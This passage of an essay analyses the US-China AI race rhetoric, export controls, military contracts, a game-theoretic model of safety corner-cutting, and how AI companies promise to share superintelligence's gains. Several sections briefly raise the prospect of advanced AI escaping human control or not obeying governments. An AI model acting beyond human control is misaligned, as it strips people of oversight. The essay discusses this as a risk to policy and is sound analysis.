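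Aschenbrenner doubted that the controls would be enough. China could already make chips with features about as small as those in Nvidia's A100, and Huawei's best AI chip gave perhaps a third to a half as much performance per dollar. In a decade, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. He also thought China could steal the algorithms, because American laboratories were so badly guarded.

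On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. David Sacks, his adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI safety, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

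Amodei drew a different lesson in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls severalfold each year, so a cheap model from DeepSeek was roughly on trend. Companies put the savings into more capable models, so chips remained just as valuable. He expected AI better than almost all people at almost everything to need millions of chips. Both countries would have such AI if China could get the chips; otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while.

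In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money, which is some evidence for Amodei's side. But R1 showed that a good laboratory could get close to the frontier despite the ban. The controls probably slow Chinese companies down over two years, but they also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, so they could have the opposite effect over ten.

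The Trump administration made the second effect its main concern. Nvidia called the controls "misguided". Sacks wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips because he thought China would otherwise develop its own. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions, which meant that two administrations had used the race with China to justify nearly opposite policies on the same product.

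### OpenAI's requests and the Action Plan

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the coming AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, the submission mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and more use of AI by the government. OpenAI also wanted to keep training its models on copyrighted work without permission. It warned that if Chinese developers could use such material and American ones could not, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI".

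The reasoning in the copyright argument applies to almost any law that protects someone from AI companies, because such a law also burdens those companies and so could help China. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, had already warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds it in China as well as the United States.

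The White House published the Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Its first line described a race for "global dominance in AI". The plan promised to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres, discourage state laws on AI and increase its military use. American companies would also export complete packages of hardware and software to friendly countries. OpenAI got much of what it had asked for, though other companies had lobbied for similar things and the administration had its own reasons to dislike regulation.

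### What Chinese founders and officials say

Chinese founders who want to build general AI mostly give reasons that would have been familiar at DeepMind. Liang, who made his money from a hedge fund, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that he started DeepSeek mainly out of curiosity. He wanted to test whether human thought is essentially a process in language, because if so, a language model might lead to AGI. In the 2024 interview, he said that AGI was the company's goal and that China could not keep following other countries' inventions forever. This second reason was patriotic, but it concerned China's originality and he did not describe a threat from the United States.

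Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, went further in September 2025. He told the company's annual conference that AGI was certain to come and was only the first step toward the real aim, a superintelligence that improves itself. He hoped it would help cure diseases, find new materials and make interstellar travel possible. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to AI and cloud computing over three years. Wu was speaking to customers who would rent Alibaba's computers, so he had as much reason as Altman to describe an ambitious future for AI.

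Officials in Beijing have been far less ambitious. The AI+ Initiative, the government's main plan for AI since August 2025, aims to spread the technology through industry and public services. It mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Transformer points out that the government has not moved to centralize control of the country's computing power, a step that a state project to build AGI would require.

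Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who study Chinese AI policy, concluded in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". Wu's later speech doesn't refute this, since Wu does not set government policy. But it makes a blanket statement about "China" less useful, because some Chinese companies are trying to build superintelligence while their government mostly wants better factories and hospitals.

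The American side is divided too. Aschenbrenner and Amodei describe a race to build a particular machine that may keep the winner ahead permanently. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". For Sacks, winning meant that the world runs on American technology. He was describing a competition for customers, which is closer to Beijing's idea of AI than to Aschenbrenner's. The two governments are certainly competing over chips, markets and military uses, but there is much weaker evidence that both are racing to superintelligence.

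### Who is supposed to benefit

| Document | Who should lead | Who is supposed to benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's AI plan, 2017 | China, by 2030 | China's economy, people and security |
| US commission's letter, 2021 | The United States, with democratic partners | Mainly Americans, through prosperity, security and welfare |
| Aschenbrenner's essay, 2024 | The United States and its allies | The free world, and humanity if the leader prevents catastrophe |
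| Altman's newspaper essay, 2024 | A coalition led by the United States | "The most people possible" |
| Amodei's essay, 2024 | A coalition of democracies | Democracies first, then countries that accept their terms |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | The United States | Americans and American industry |

A government can plausibly say that its own citizens gain from leading in a valuable technology. Claiming that humanity gains when the United States wins also requires showing that the winner will share, and other countries would have little power to insist on this if the winner had an overwhelming advantage. Altman and Amodei rely on the winners being democracies. That is a serious reason, since voters and courts can restrain a government, but those voters are all in the winning countries. People elsewhere, such as a farmer in Nigeria, would be represented in neither the coalition nor China's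 State Council.

### Military work

The race argument has changed what companies are willing to build. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to design AI for weapons. It removed the promise on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, explained the new principles by citing a global competition over AI, in which they believed democracies should lead. In 2014, Hassabis had made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google.

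OpenAI's rules prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. That December it agreed to work on defences against drones with Anduril, a weapons company, and the two companies said in their announcement that the accelerating race between the United States and China made this a pivotal moment. In June 2025, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Both companies were surely also competing for government money, but rivalry with China gave them a public reason that employees who had objected to Maven might accept.

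Anthropic was willing to do military work, and its models were already running on the Pentagon's classified networks when it fell out with the department in early 2026. In his AI strategy that January, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. He wanted contracts to permit any lawful use, but Anthropic refused to permit two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

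Amodei defended the refusal on 26 February while keeping the race argument. He wrote that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries, and that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But he thought mass surveillance would undermine the democracy it was meant to protect, and current AI was too unreliable to control weapons on its own. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally applied to suppliers from hostile countries. Anthropic sued, and the first rulings that spring were mixed.

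OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It said the contract reflected similar limits. But OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", so the limits depend heavily on existing law and on the company's technical safeguards.

Both sides in the dispute wanted America to stay ahead of China, so the race argument couldn't settle it. They disagreed about who should decide how the winner may use the technology. Hegseth thought an elected government should decide, and many people who dislike both of the disputed uses would agree that a company should not control an army. Amodei claimed only the right not to sell. But if general AI is as decisive as he says, a government is unlikely to let a supplier keep that right for long.

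### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out mathematically how a race could lead careful people to take large risks. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

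c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who succeeds when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

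Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster if the team wins, which it does one time in n, or ε/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

s = μ / (e × n)

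If this value is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity makes the race more dangerous. A larger μ makes it safer, because differences in skill then matter more than what a team can gain by being reckless.

The mechanism is different if every team knows every other team's capability. Let the leader be ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by at least Δ. That isn't worth it if Δ is greater than the value of beating the leader, e × s. The leader can therefore win with a safety level of

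s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. The table applies the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived to the case μ = 2.

| Enmity (e) | Teams (n) | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. Sharing this information among all teams can be safer or more dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 42 percent if every team knows all capabilities and 56 percent if each knows only its own. Adding teams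 can also lower the risk when skill matters a lot and capabilities are private, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

The most capable team wins in every version. It would also win if every team took full precautions, so cutting them makes a disaster more likely without changing the winner. All the teams would gain from an agreement to be careful, but each would be tempted to break it.

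The formula for a visible leader supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a bigger lead increases safety, but it equally supports reducing enmity. If the leader is ahead by 0.5 and enmity is 1, the risk is 50 percent, and either doubling the lead or halving the enmity removes it. Speeches about an existential struggle with China presumably raise enmity, so a politician who wants a lead for the sake of safety may cancel its benefit by giving them.

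People also accept more risk when enmity is high. If a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction, the risk cutoff is close to 100 percent, as it was in Good's argument about survival. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compared this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warned that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Schmidt had chaired the commission that said America must win. In January 2025, Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had bought a newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

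In the model, teams can't invest to increase their capability, attack one another or decide not to build, and the race has a single winner. The model also doesn't specify whether the teams are two countries or a dozen companies, though that choice changes n, e and Δ.

### Is the race real?

Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about the language of a race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), when few politicians had heard of AGI. They described three dangers. Talk of a race can discourage cooperation and careful debate even if nobody is racing. An actual race can lead to war or to less care over safety. And if someone wins, power may become dangerously concentrated. The first danger was the least obvious, but it now has the most evidence. According to Samm Sacks, a researcher quoted by Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the opening line of the United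 States' Action Plan had made life much harder for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was calling the race for global dominance largely a fiction. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that the real race to AGI is mostly between companies based in the United States, and that many of those promoting the Chinese threat stand to profit from it. Scale AI and Palantir, which both warned Congress or the public about China, won big defence contracts. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund based on his thesis, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. In those hearings, alternatives to the industry's preferred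 rules came across as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

Aschenbrenner's financial interest does not make his argument wrong, and he invested in line with it. He also anticipated the objection about China's intentions. He argued that Beijing would start racing once it understood what AGI meant, as Google had done after ChatGPT, not that it was already racing in 2024. A country that waited for proof, he argued, would have wasted its lead. China's 2017 plan makes that fear reasonable, since it refers to first-mover advantage. But the argument is hard to test, because any Chinese restraint can count as a sign that Beijing does not yet understand what AGI means. An American crash programme would also be the most likely thing to make Beijing realise this and start racing.

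The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, objected in 2025 to the goal of building AGI. It called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", so vague and absolute that it takes priority over everything else, including the harm AI already does. It also blamed people who warn of extinction for making governments want AI more by describing it as all-powerful. Altman's 2015 email and the motives behind the chip controls both support that charge. AI Now was also sceptical about the technology, citing a survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That scepticism looks weaker now, because AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

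*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) responds to Amodei, who had written the same month that a Chinese lead would let China "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that AI is powerful and that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he argues that the case for racing leaves out steps. He asks what the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and engineers, and building drones takes all of those. Amodei could reply that sufficiently advanced AI would design the robots and run the factories, but Bauschard asks why we should assume that such a system would still obey any government.

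That question reveals a tension in the argument for racing. The more powerful its proponents expect AI to be, the more winning matters, but the less sure they can be that the winner will control what it has built. Amodei answers that American companies are taking care to prevent a loss of control and Chinese companies are not. If he is right, an American victory is safer, but how much safer depends on how well those precautions work under the pressure of the race.

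A large lead may also be dangerous in itself. Bauschard points out that if China saw an American victory approaching, it might act first, perhaps against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that racing to superintelligence defeats itself, because a technology decisive enough to justify a race would also justify a rival's attack to stop it. Since both countries have nuclear weapons, Rendall and colleagues doubt that either would start a war over a program that still looked harmless, but they think the danger would grow sharply once a rival's AI was visibly improving itself.

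Rendall and colleagues add that a decisive American victory could empower a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner had acknowledged that anyone would find it hard to resist using such power, and hoped that Americans could rely on the wisdom of their Constitution's framers. Rendall and colleagues want the two governments to begin with joint research on safety, so that whoever builds superintelligence first knows more about how to control it. Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties applies less to joint research, because a country can share a method for controlling AI without trusting its rival to stop building. But some safety research also makes AI more capable, so each government would have to decide which results it could safely share.

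## 2025 to mid-2026: personal empowerment, abundance and investors

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump announced Stargate, a company that intended to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. Rivalry with other countries was one of the reasons he and his guests gave. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) promised that the project would secure American leadership in AI, create hundreds of thousands of American jobs, bring industry back to the United States and help protect the country and its allies.

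Sam Altman said at the White House that diseases would "get cured at an unprecedented rate", according to Just Security, though the written announcement didn't mention cures. Trump talked mostly about buildings and jobs. Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, spoke of a superintelligence beyond AGI that would solve problems nobody had expected to solve.

These reasons depend on different things. Building data centres creates construction jobs whether or not the computers turn out to be useful, so people can support it for the jobs without believing in AGI. The security argument depends on having better models than China's, and cures require laboratories and clinical trials as well as models. Combining the reasons helped win over people who wanted different things, such as investors, officials and people living near data centres. But the promise of jobs conflicts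 with the goal of building AGI, which OpenAI defined as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If Stargate achieved that goal, it would threaten far more jobs than it created.

### A superintelligence for each person

By the summer of 2025, several companies had declared superintelligence their goal, and their leaders began to explain what it would do for ordinary people. In June, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was close to building it. He expected intelligence and energy to become so abundant in the 2030s that, with good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He also expected the price of intelligence to eventually fall close to the price of the electricity it uses. He put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so a thousand queries would use about five cents' worth of electricity at typical American prices.

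Altman admitted that whole classes of jobs would disappear. He thought people would invent new ones, and said a farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake. That is a fair reason to doubt that people will run out of things to do, but it doesn't help someone who loses a job at 55. To help people in that position, Altman relied on new policies that a much richer world could afford.

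He proposed solving alignment first, so that AI would reliably act on what people collectively want in the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". The order matters because giving everyone a system that nobody can control would spread the danger. He didn't say who would confirm that alignment was solved, or what OpenAI would do if superintelligence arrived before then.

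Altman gave social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI because they learn to keep people scrolling at the expense of what they want from their lives. Seven weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which runs some of the biggest feeds, published *Personal Superintelligence*. He promised everyone a superintelligence that would help them reach their goals, be better friends and become who they wanted to be. His main warning was that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on "a dole of its output".

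Zuckerberg was right that people want more from life than an income. But he also wanted the assistant to know its user deeply and to see and hear through the user's glasses. The assistant could use that information to help someone stop scrolling or to keep them scrolling, and Meta has a financial reason to do the latter because it makes most of its money from advertising.

In September, Altman used the promise of abundance in *Abundant Intelligence* to argue for building much faster. He suggested that people might eventually consider access to AI a fundamental human right. With 10 gigawatts of computing, he wrote, AI might work out how to cure cancer, or how to tutor every student on Earth. Without enough computing, people would have to choose between the two, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure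 every week. A year's output from it would need more than a tenth as much power as the United States uses on average.

The essay doesn't mention any danger from AI. Altman presented the alternative to building more computing as a choice between cancer patients and schoolchildren, which made any limit on building look cruel. But more computing wouldn't end such choices, because people would soon find other uses for it, and if companies sell it to the highest bidder, the richest users will decide what it is used for. Altman also called more computing "the literal key to increasing revenue", which is a good reason for OpenAI to build but has little to do with human rights.

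Mustafa Suleyman, who had pressed for an ethics board at DeepMind and now ran Microsoft's AI division, was the most worried of the three about losing control. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wrote that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met had a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs was "a crazy suicide mission". He proposed systems that would mostly specialise in one field and have limited freedom to act by themselves. They would provide expert medical care everywhere, help make clean energy cheap before 2040, and give an AI companion to everyone who wanted one.

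His best evidence was a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed 85 percent of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20 percent for doctors. The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, so the real gap is probably smaller. The system also ran on general-purpose language models and did best with one of OpenAI's, so it doesn't show that medicine can do without general AI. The companion fits his plan even worse, because an assistant that helps with homework, errands and loneliness can't specialise in one field.

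Suleyman said Microsoft rejected the idea of a race to AGI. He announced the new team nine days after a revised contract with OpenAI freed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own.

### Using a superintelligence and controlling one

In August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg turned his fear of concentrated power into a theory of how to make AI safe. He argued that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everybody, because people's values conflict, but that people could keep one another in check if everyone had one. He gave the example that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if both sides had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today.

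The example works because a lawsuit has two opposed sides and a judge. Someone who releases an engineered virus faces no opponent of that kind, and a victim with an equally clever assistant would still need somebody to manufacture a vaccine. Greg Brockman's 2016 argument at OpenAI, that many equally capable agents could restrain one bad actor, had the same weakness. Zuckerberg replied that police and armies would have more computing power than criminals, and he called for humility about biological risks in particular. He had argued that the balance of power should favour individuals, but for the greatest dangers he relied on governments being stronger than individuals.

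Zuckerberg also compared one person having superintelligence with everyone having it. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, points out that he skipped the possibility in between, where everyone has some but a few have much more. Meta's plan to offer free versions to billions of people and auction additional computing power would produce that outcome. A tenant and her landlord might both have a superintelligent lawyer, but the landlord could pay for his to spend a thousand times as long on the case. Zuckerberg said the auction would direct computing power to whatever people collectively find most valuable, but what people bid depends on how much they can pay.

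PPC Land also found that the essay never mentions advertising, which earned Meta $59.36 billion in one quarter of 2026. Zuckerberg wrote that invention, not automation, would be superintelligence's greatest contribution, but Meta's largest disclosed AI business automates work that ad buyers used to do.

Altman described a similar choice in his April 2026 essay *Our principles*, between a few companies controlling superintelligence and people holding power in a decentralised way. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that he left out a third possibility, many competing providers. A person with an OpenAI account can use the company's AI, but OpenAI sets the rules and price and can close the account. Giving everyone on Earth an account would make use of the AI extremely decentralised but leave OpenAI in control of it.

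Altman himself evidently felt the attraction of control. He wrote on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology broadly so that no one has the ring (quoted in Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). In *The Lord of the Rings*, the source of the image, the heroes decide that nobody can use the ring safely, so they destroy it.

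### The principles and the charter

*Our principles* is the closest thing OpenAI has published to a new version of its 2018 charter. The two documents state the same mission, but most of their commitments differ.

| Subject | Charter, 2018 | Principles, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | A "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity | No fiduciary duty |
| A careful rival close to AGI | OpenAI will stop competing and help | OpenAI expects to work with others at times before going further |
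| Conflicts of interest | OpenAI will minimise them | No promise |
| Research | OpenAI will share safety research and publish most other work for now | No promise to publish |
| Users | No promise of individual freedom | As much autonomy as OpenAI reasonably can allow |
| Prosperity | Benefits for all, with no account of how | Cheap AI for everyone, and perhaps "new economic models" |
| Computers | "Substantial resources" | "Huge amounts" of infrastructure, so that everyone can share in prosperity |
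| Changes of policy | No promise to explain them | OpenAI will explain when, how and why its principles change |

The charter uses the term AGI 12 times in about 400 words. The principles are more than twice as long but use it only twice, once in the mission and once in a reference to "other AGI efforts". Desmarais concludes that OpenAI is less concerned with AGI than it was. OpenAI does talk about AGI less, but Altman also wrote about superintelligence and "truly general AI", and the company would probably not need so many data centres if it had lost interest in the goal.

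The omission of the charter's promise to step aside for a careful rival matters more. Altman instead expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety problems before continuing. Because this is a prediction rather than a promise, OpenAI can't break it. But it covers a situation the charter didn't, in which several laboratories are about equally advanced and all need to wait.

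The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Altman didn't say whether the principles replaced it, so it is unclear whether the old promise to step aside still holds. Desmarais reports that OpenAI will no longer step aside, which is a stronger claim than the two documents support. But Altman's essay promised openness about changes of principle while dropping OpenAI's most demanding principle without comment.

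The principles also make personal empowerment conditional. Altman could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give people less power over AI so that society could cope with its dangers. He gave no threshold for this and didn't say whether the decision would go through the democratic processes he wanted for key decisions.

### Automating research but not everything

In *Built for broad benefit* (8 June 2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want." They thought such a future would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. They also called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

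The company's three goals in the same essay are, in order, to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. The previous autumn, OpenAI had aimed to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026). Altman and Pachocki modestly scaled back that aim, and now expected AI to do perhaps a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by then, in tandem with human researchers.

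They defended automated research as a safety measure because they thought people would need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment. But the same automated researcher could also make AI more capable, and they expected AI systems doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years.

People could keep the jobs they like even if a machine could do almost any job. But that decision would belong to OpenAI's customers rather than OpenAI, and an employer with a cheaper way to get the work done has a strong reason to use it. Altman and Pachocki named no law, contract or price that would stop an employer from doing so.

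### Five ways to share the gains

Altman's "universal prosperity" could reach people in at least five ways, and they depend on different decisions.

| Way of sharing | Example | Who sets the amount | Who may miss out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | A free personal assistant | The company that runs it | People who need more than the free version |
| Prices | Cheaper legal advice or medicine | Costs and competition | People whose wages fall faster than prices |
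| Ownership | Shares in AI companies | Investors and founders | The many people who own few or no shares |
| Taxes | Altman's 2021 plan for an annual dividend | Legislators | People in other countries |
| Charity | Grants from a company's foundation | The donor | Anyone the donor doesn't choose |

OpenAI has emphasised access and prices. In March 2026 Altman said he wanted AI to become "too cheap to meter" and to "flood the world with intelligence", according to Fortune (2026). The head of the US Atomic Energy Commission made the same promise about electricity in 1954, but households still pay for electricity. OpenAI has a better record on price, since the cost of a given level of AI ability has fallen very quickly. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) says abundance is part of both the company's mission and its economic engine.

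Low prices benefit customers without anyone having to distribute the gains, but they can't make up for a lost wage. Suppose AI halves the price of things that take up 30 percent of a household's income. The household's cost of living falls by 15 percent, so it ends up poorer if its income falls by more than that, and if it loses its only wage, it has nothing to spend at the new prices.

### The profit cap and what replaced it

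OpenAI once limited how much its investors could make. When it created a for-profit company in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, so an investment of $10 million could return at most $1 billion. It expected to set lower caps for later investors. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. If AGI created wealth on the scale OpenAI's founders imagined, most of OpenAI's share would therefore belong to an organisation whose stated duty was to humanity.

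A year later Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a version that any company could adopt, the Windfall Clause. A company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. In one illustrative schedule, the company owes nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of any profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year. A company with annual profits of $2 trillion would therefore owe

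1% × ($1.2 trillion − $0.12 trillion) + 20% × ($2 trillion − $1.2 trillion) ≈ $171 billion

The proposal's strength is that companies would commit while such profits are only a possibility, when a promise costs them almost nothing. They would find it much harder to agree once they were rich. The proposal's weakness is that it is based on profits, which a company can keep low for years by spending its revenue on more data centres. No leading laboratory is known to have signed such a promise.

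OpenAI removed its profit cap in a restructuring completed on 28 October 2025. Altman had said in May that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. OpenAI was also under pressure from investors, because a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank could have shrunk by half if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, in which investors own ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, and Microsoft about 27 percent.

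Whether the Foundation gained from this depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Let K be the most that all the capped investors could have collected, and V everything the company eventually pays out. Ignoring other claims, the nonprofit would have received V − K under the cap, and will receive 0.26 × V now. These are equal when

V = K / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 × K

Suppose, for illustration, that K was $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have got nothing under the cap but would get $260 billion under the new arrangement. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, it would have got $9 trillion under the cap but would get $2.6 trillion under the new arrangement. The new arrangement is therefore better for the Foundation if OpenAI becomes an ordinary giant company, and far worse if AGI produces the wealth Altman cited as a reason to build it. The Foundation can also receive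 more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make up some of the difference.

AI Coachella Valley (2026), a local business newsletter, valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI at roughly $220 billion in June 2026. That figure is the Foundation's October 2025 stake multiplied by OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, so it is too high if new investors had diluted the stake by then. Even so, the stake would make the Foundation one of the richest charities in history. The Foundation began with three programmes: curing diseases, making society more resilient to AI, and supporting civil society. Its directors choose the causes, and people who lose their jobs to AI have no special claim on the money.

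The Foundation also appoints OpenAI's directors, so it kept control with barely a quarter of the shares, although at first nearly the same people sat on both boards. OpenAI had planned to end that control. In April 2025, former employees and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the change. Their letter, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, described OpenAI's founding as an attempt to solve the problem of profit-driven AGI development. Within two weeks, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

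In a September 2026 interview, Altman said that the nonprofit would still govern OpenAI after it sold shares to the public, and that the mission would come first. Asked what would happen if the share price fell as a result, he answered, "Then it falls." *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) also reports that Altman owns no shares directly and regrets it, because people distrust a founder whose motive they can't see. When the interviewer suggested power as the motive, he said that "would be closer to true", then described it as having the most interesting and impactful job in the world.

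A body with the legal power to protect a company's mission can still lose to the company's owner. Fortune (2026) gives the example of Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board was supposed to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it. Unilever dismissed the brand's chief executive in a political dispute, having only "informed" the board, and later spun off its ice cream businesses. OpenAI's Foundation has more power than that board had, because it can replace the company's directors. It is less clear whether the Foundation would use that power if doing so reduced the value of its own $220 billion holding.

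### Giving away wealth and keeping votes

Anthropic separated wealth from control in a different way. Its seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80 percent of their shares. Each owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83, reported in the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), each stake is worth about $20 billion, of which the founder would keep $4 billion.

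They can do this without losing control of the company. The separate company that the founders own gets its 50.1 percent of the votes from one special share, and a founder could give away 98 percent of their other shares and still have a say in how to use those votes. If most of the founders can't agree, the separate company splits its votes in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The special share disappears once the separate company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The prospectus warned that until then, public shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote.

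The Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders' share, elects the majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the trustees are supposed to bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October they were the head of a health charity, the head of a security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks they would govern a company well but are not an AI safety body, and their backgrounds support this view. He adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

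This structure protects Anthropic from shareholders who might want it to take more risks for profit. It gives no vote to the rest of humanity, which the company's certificate names as the beneficiary. That may not matter much for safety if the founders are as careful as they believe they are, but the arrangement relies heavily on the judgement of seven people.

A week before filing the prospectus, Anthropic also announced a charitable fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) proposed to give the fund 5 percent of the company's shares and let the board add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If each rise is measured from the previous one, a tenfold increase in value would include five of them and could bring the fund's share to 15 percent. Like the Windfall Clause, the fund would receive a larger share as the company got richer, but the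 additions would be optional. Anthropic said the fund might make direct payments to particular groups and could, for example, address the problems of workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that Anthropic hadn't said who would oversee the fund or receive its money. Together with earlier pledges, the fund would commit about 20 percent of Anthropic's shares to public benefit. Those shares would be worth about $280 billion at the offer price. Adding the OpenAI Foundation's $220 billion gives $500 billion, a very large sum for charity and enough for a one-time payment of about $60 to each person on Earth.

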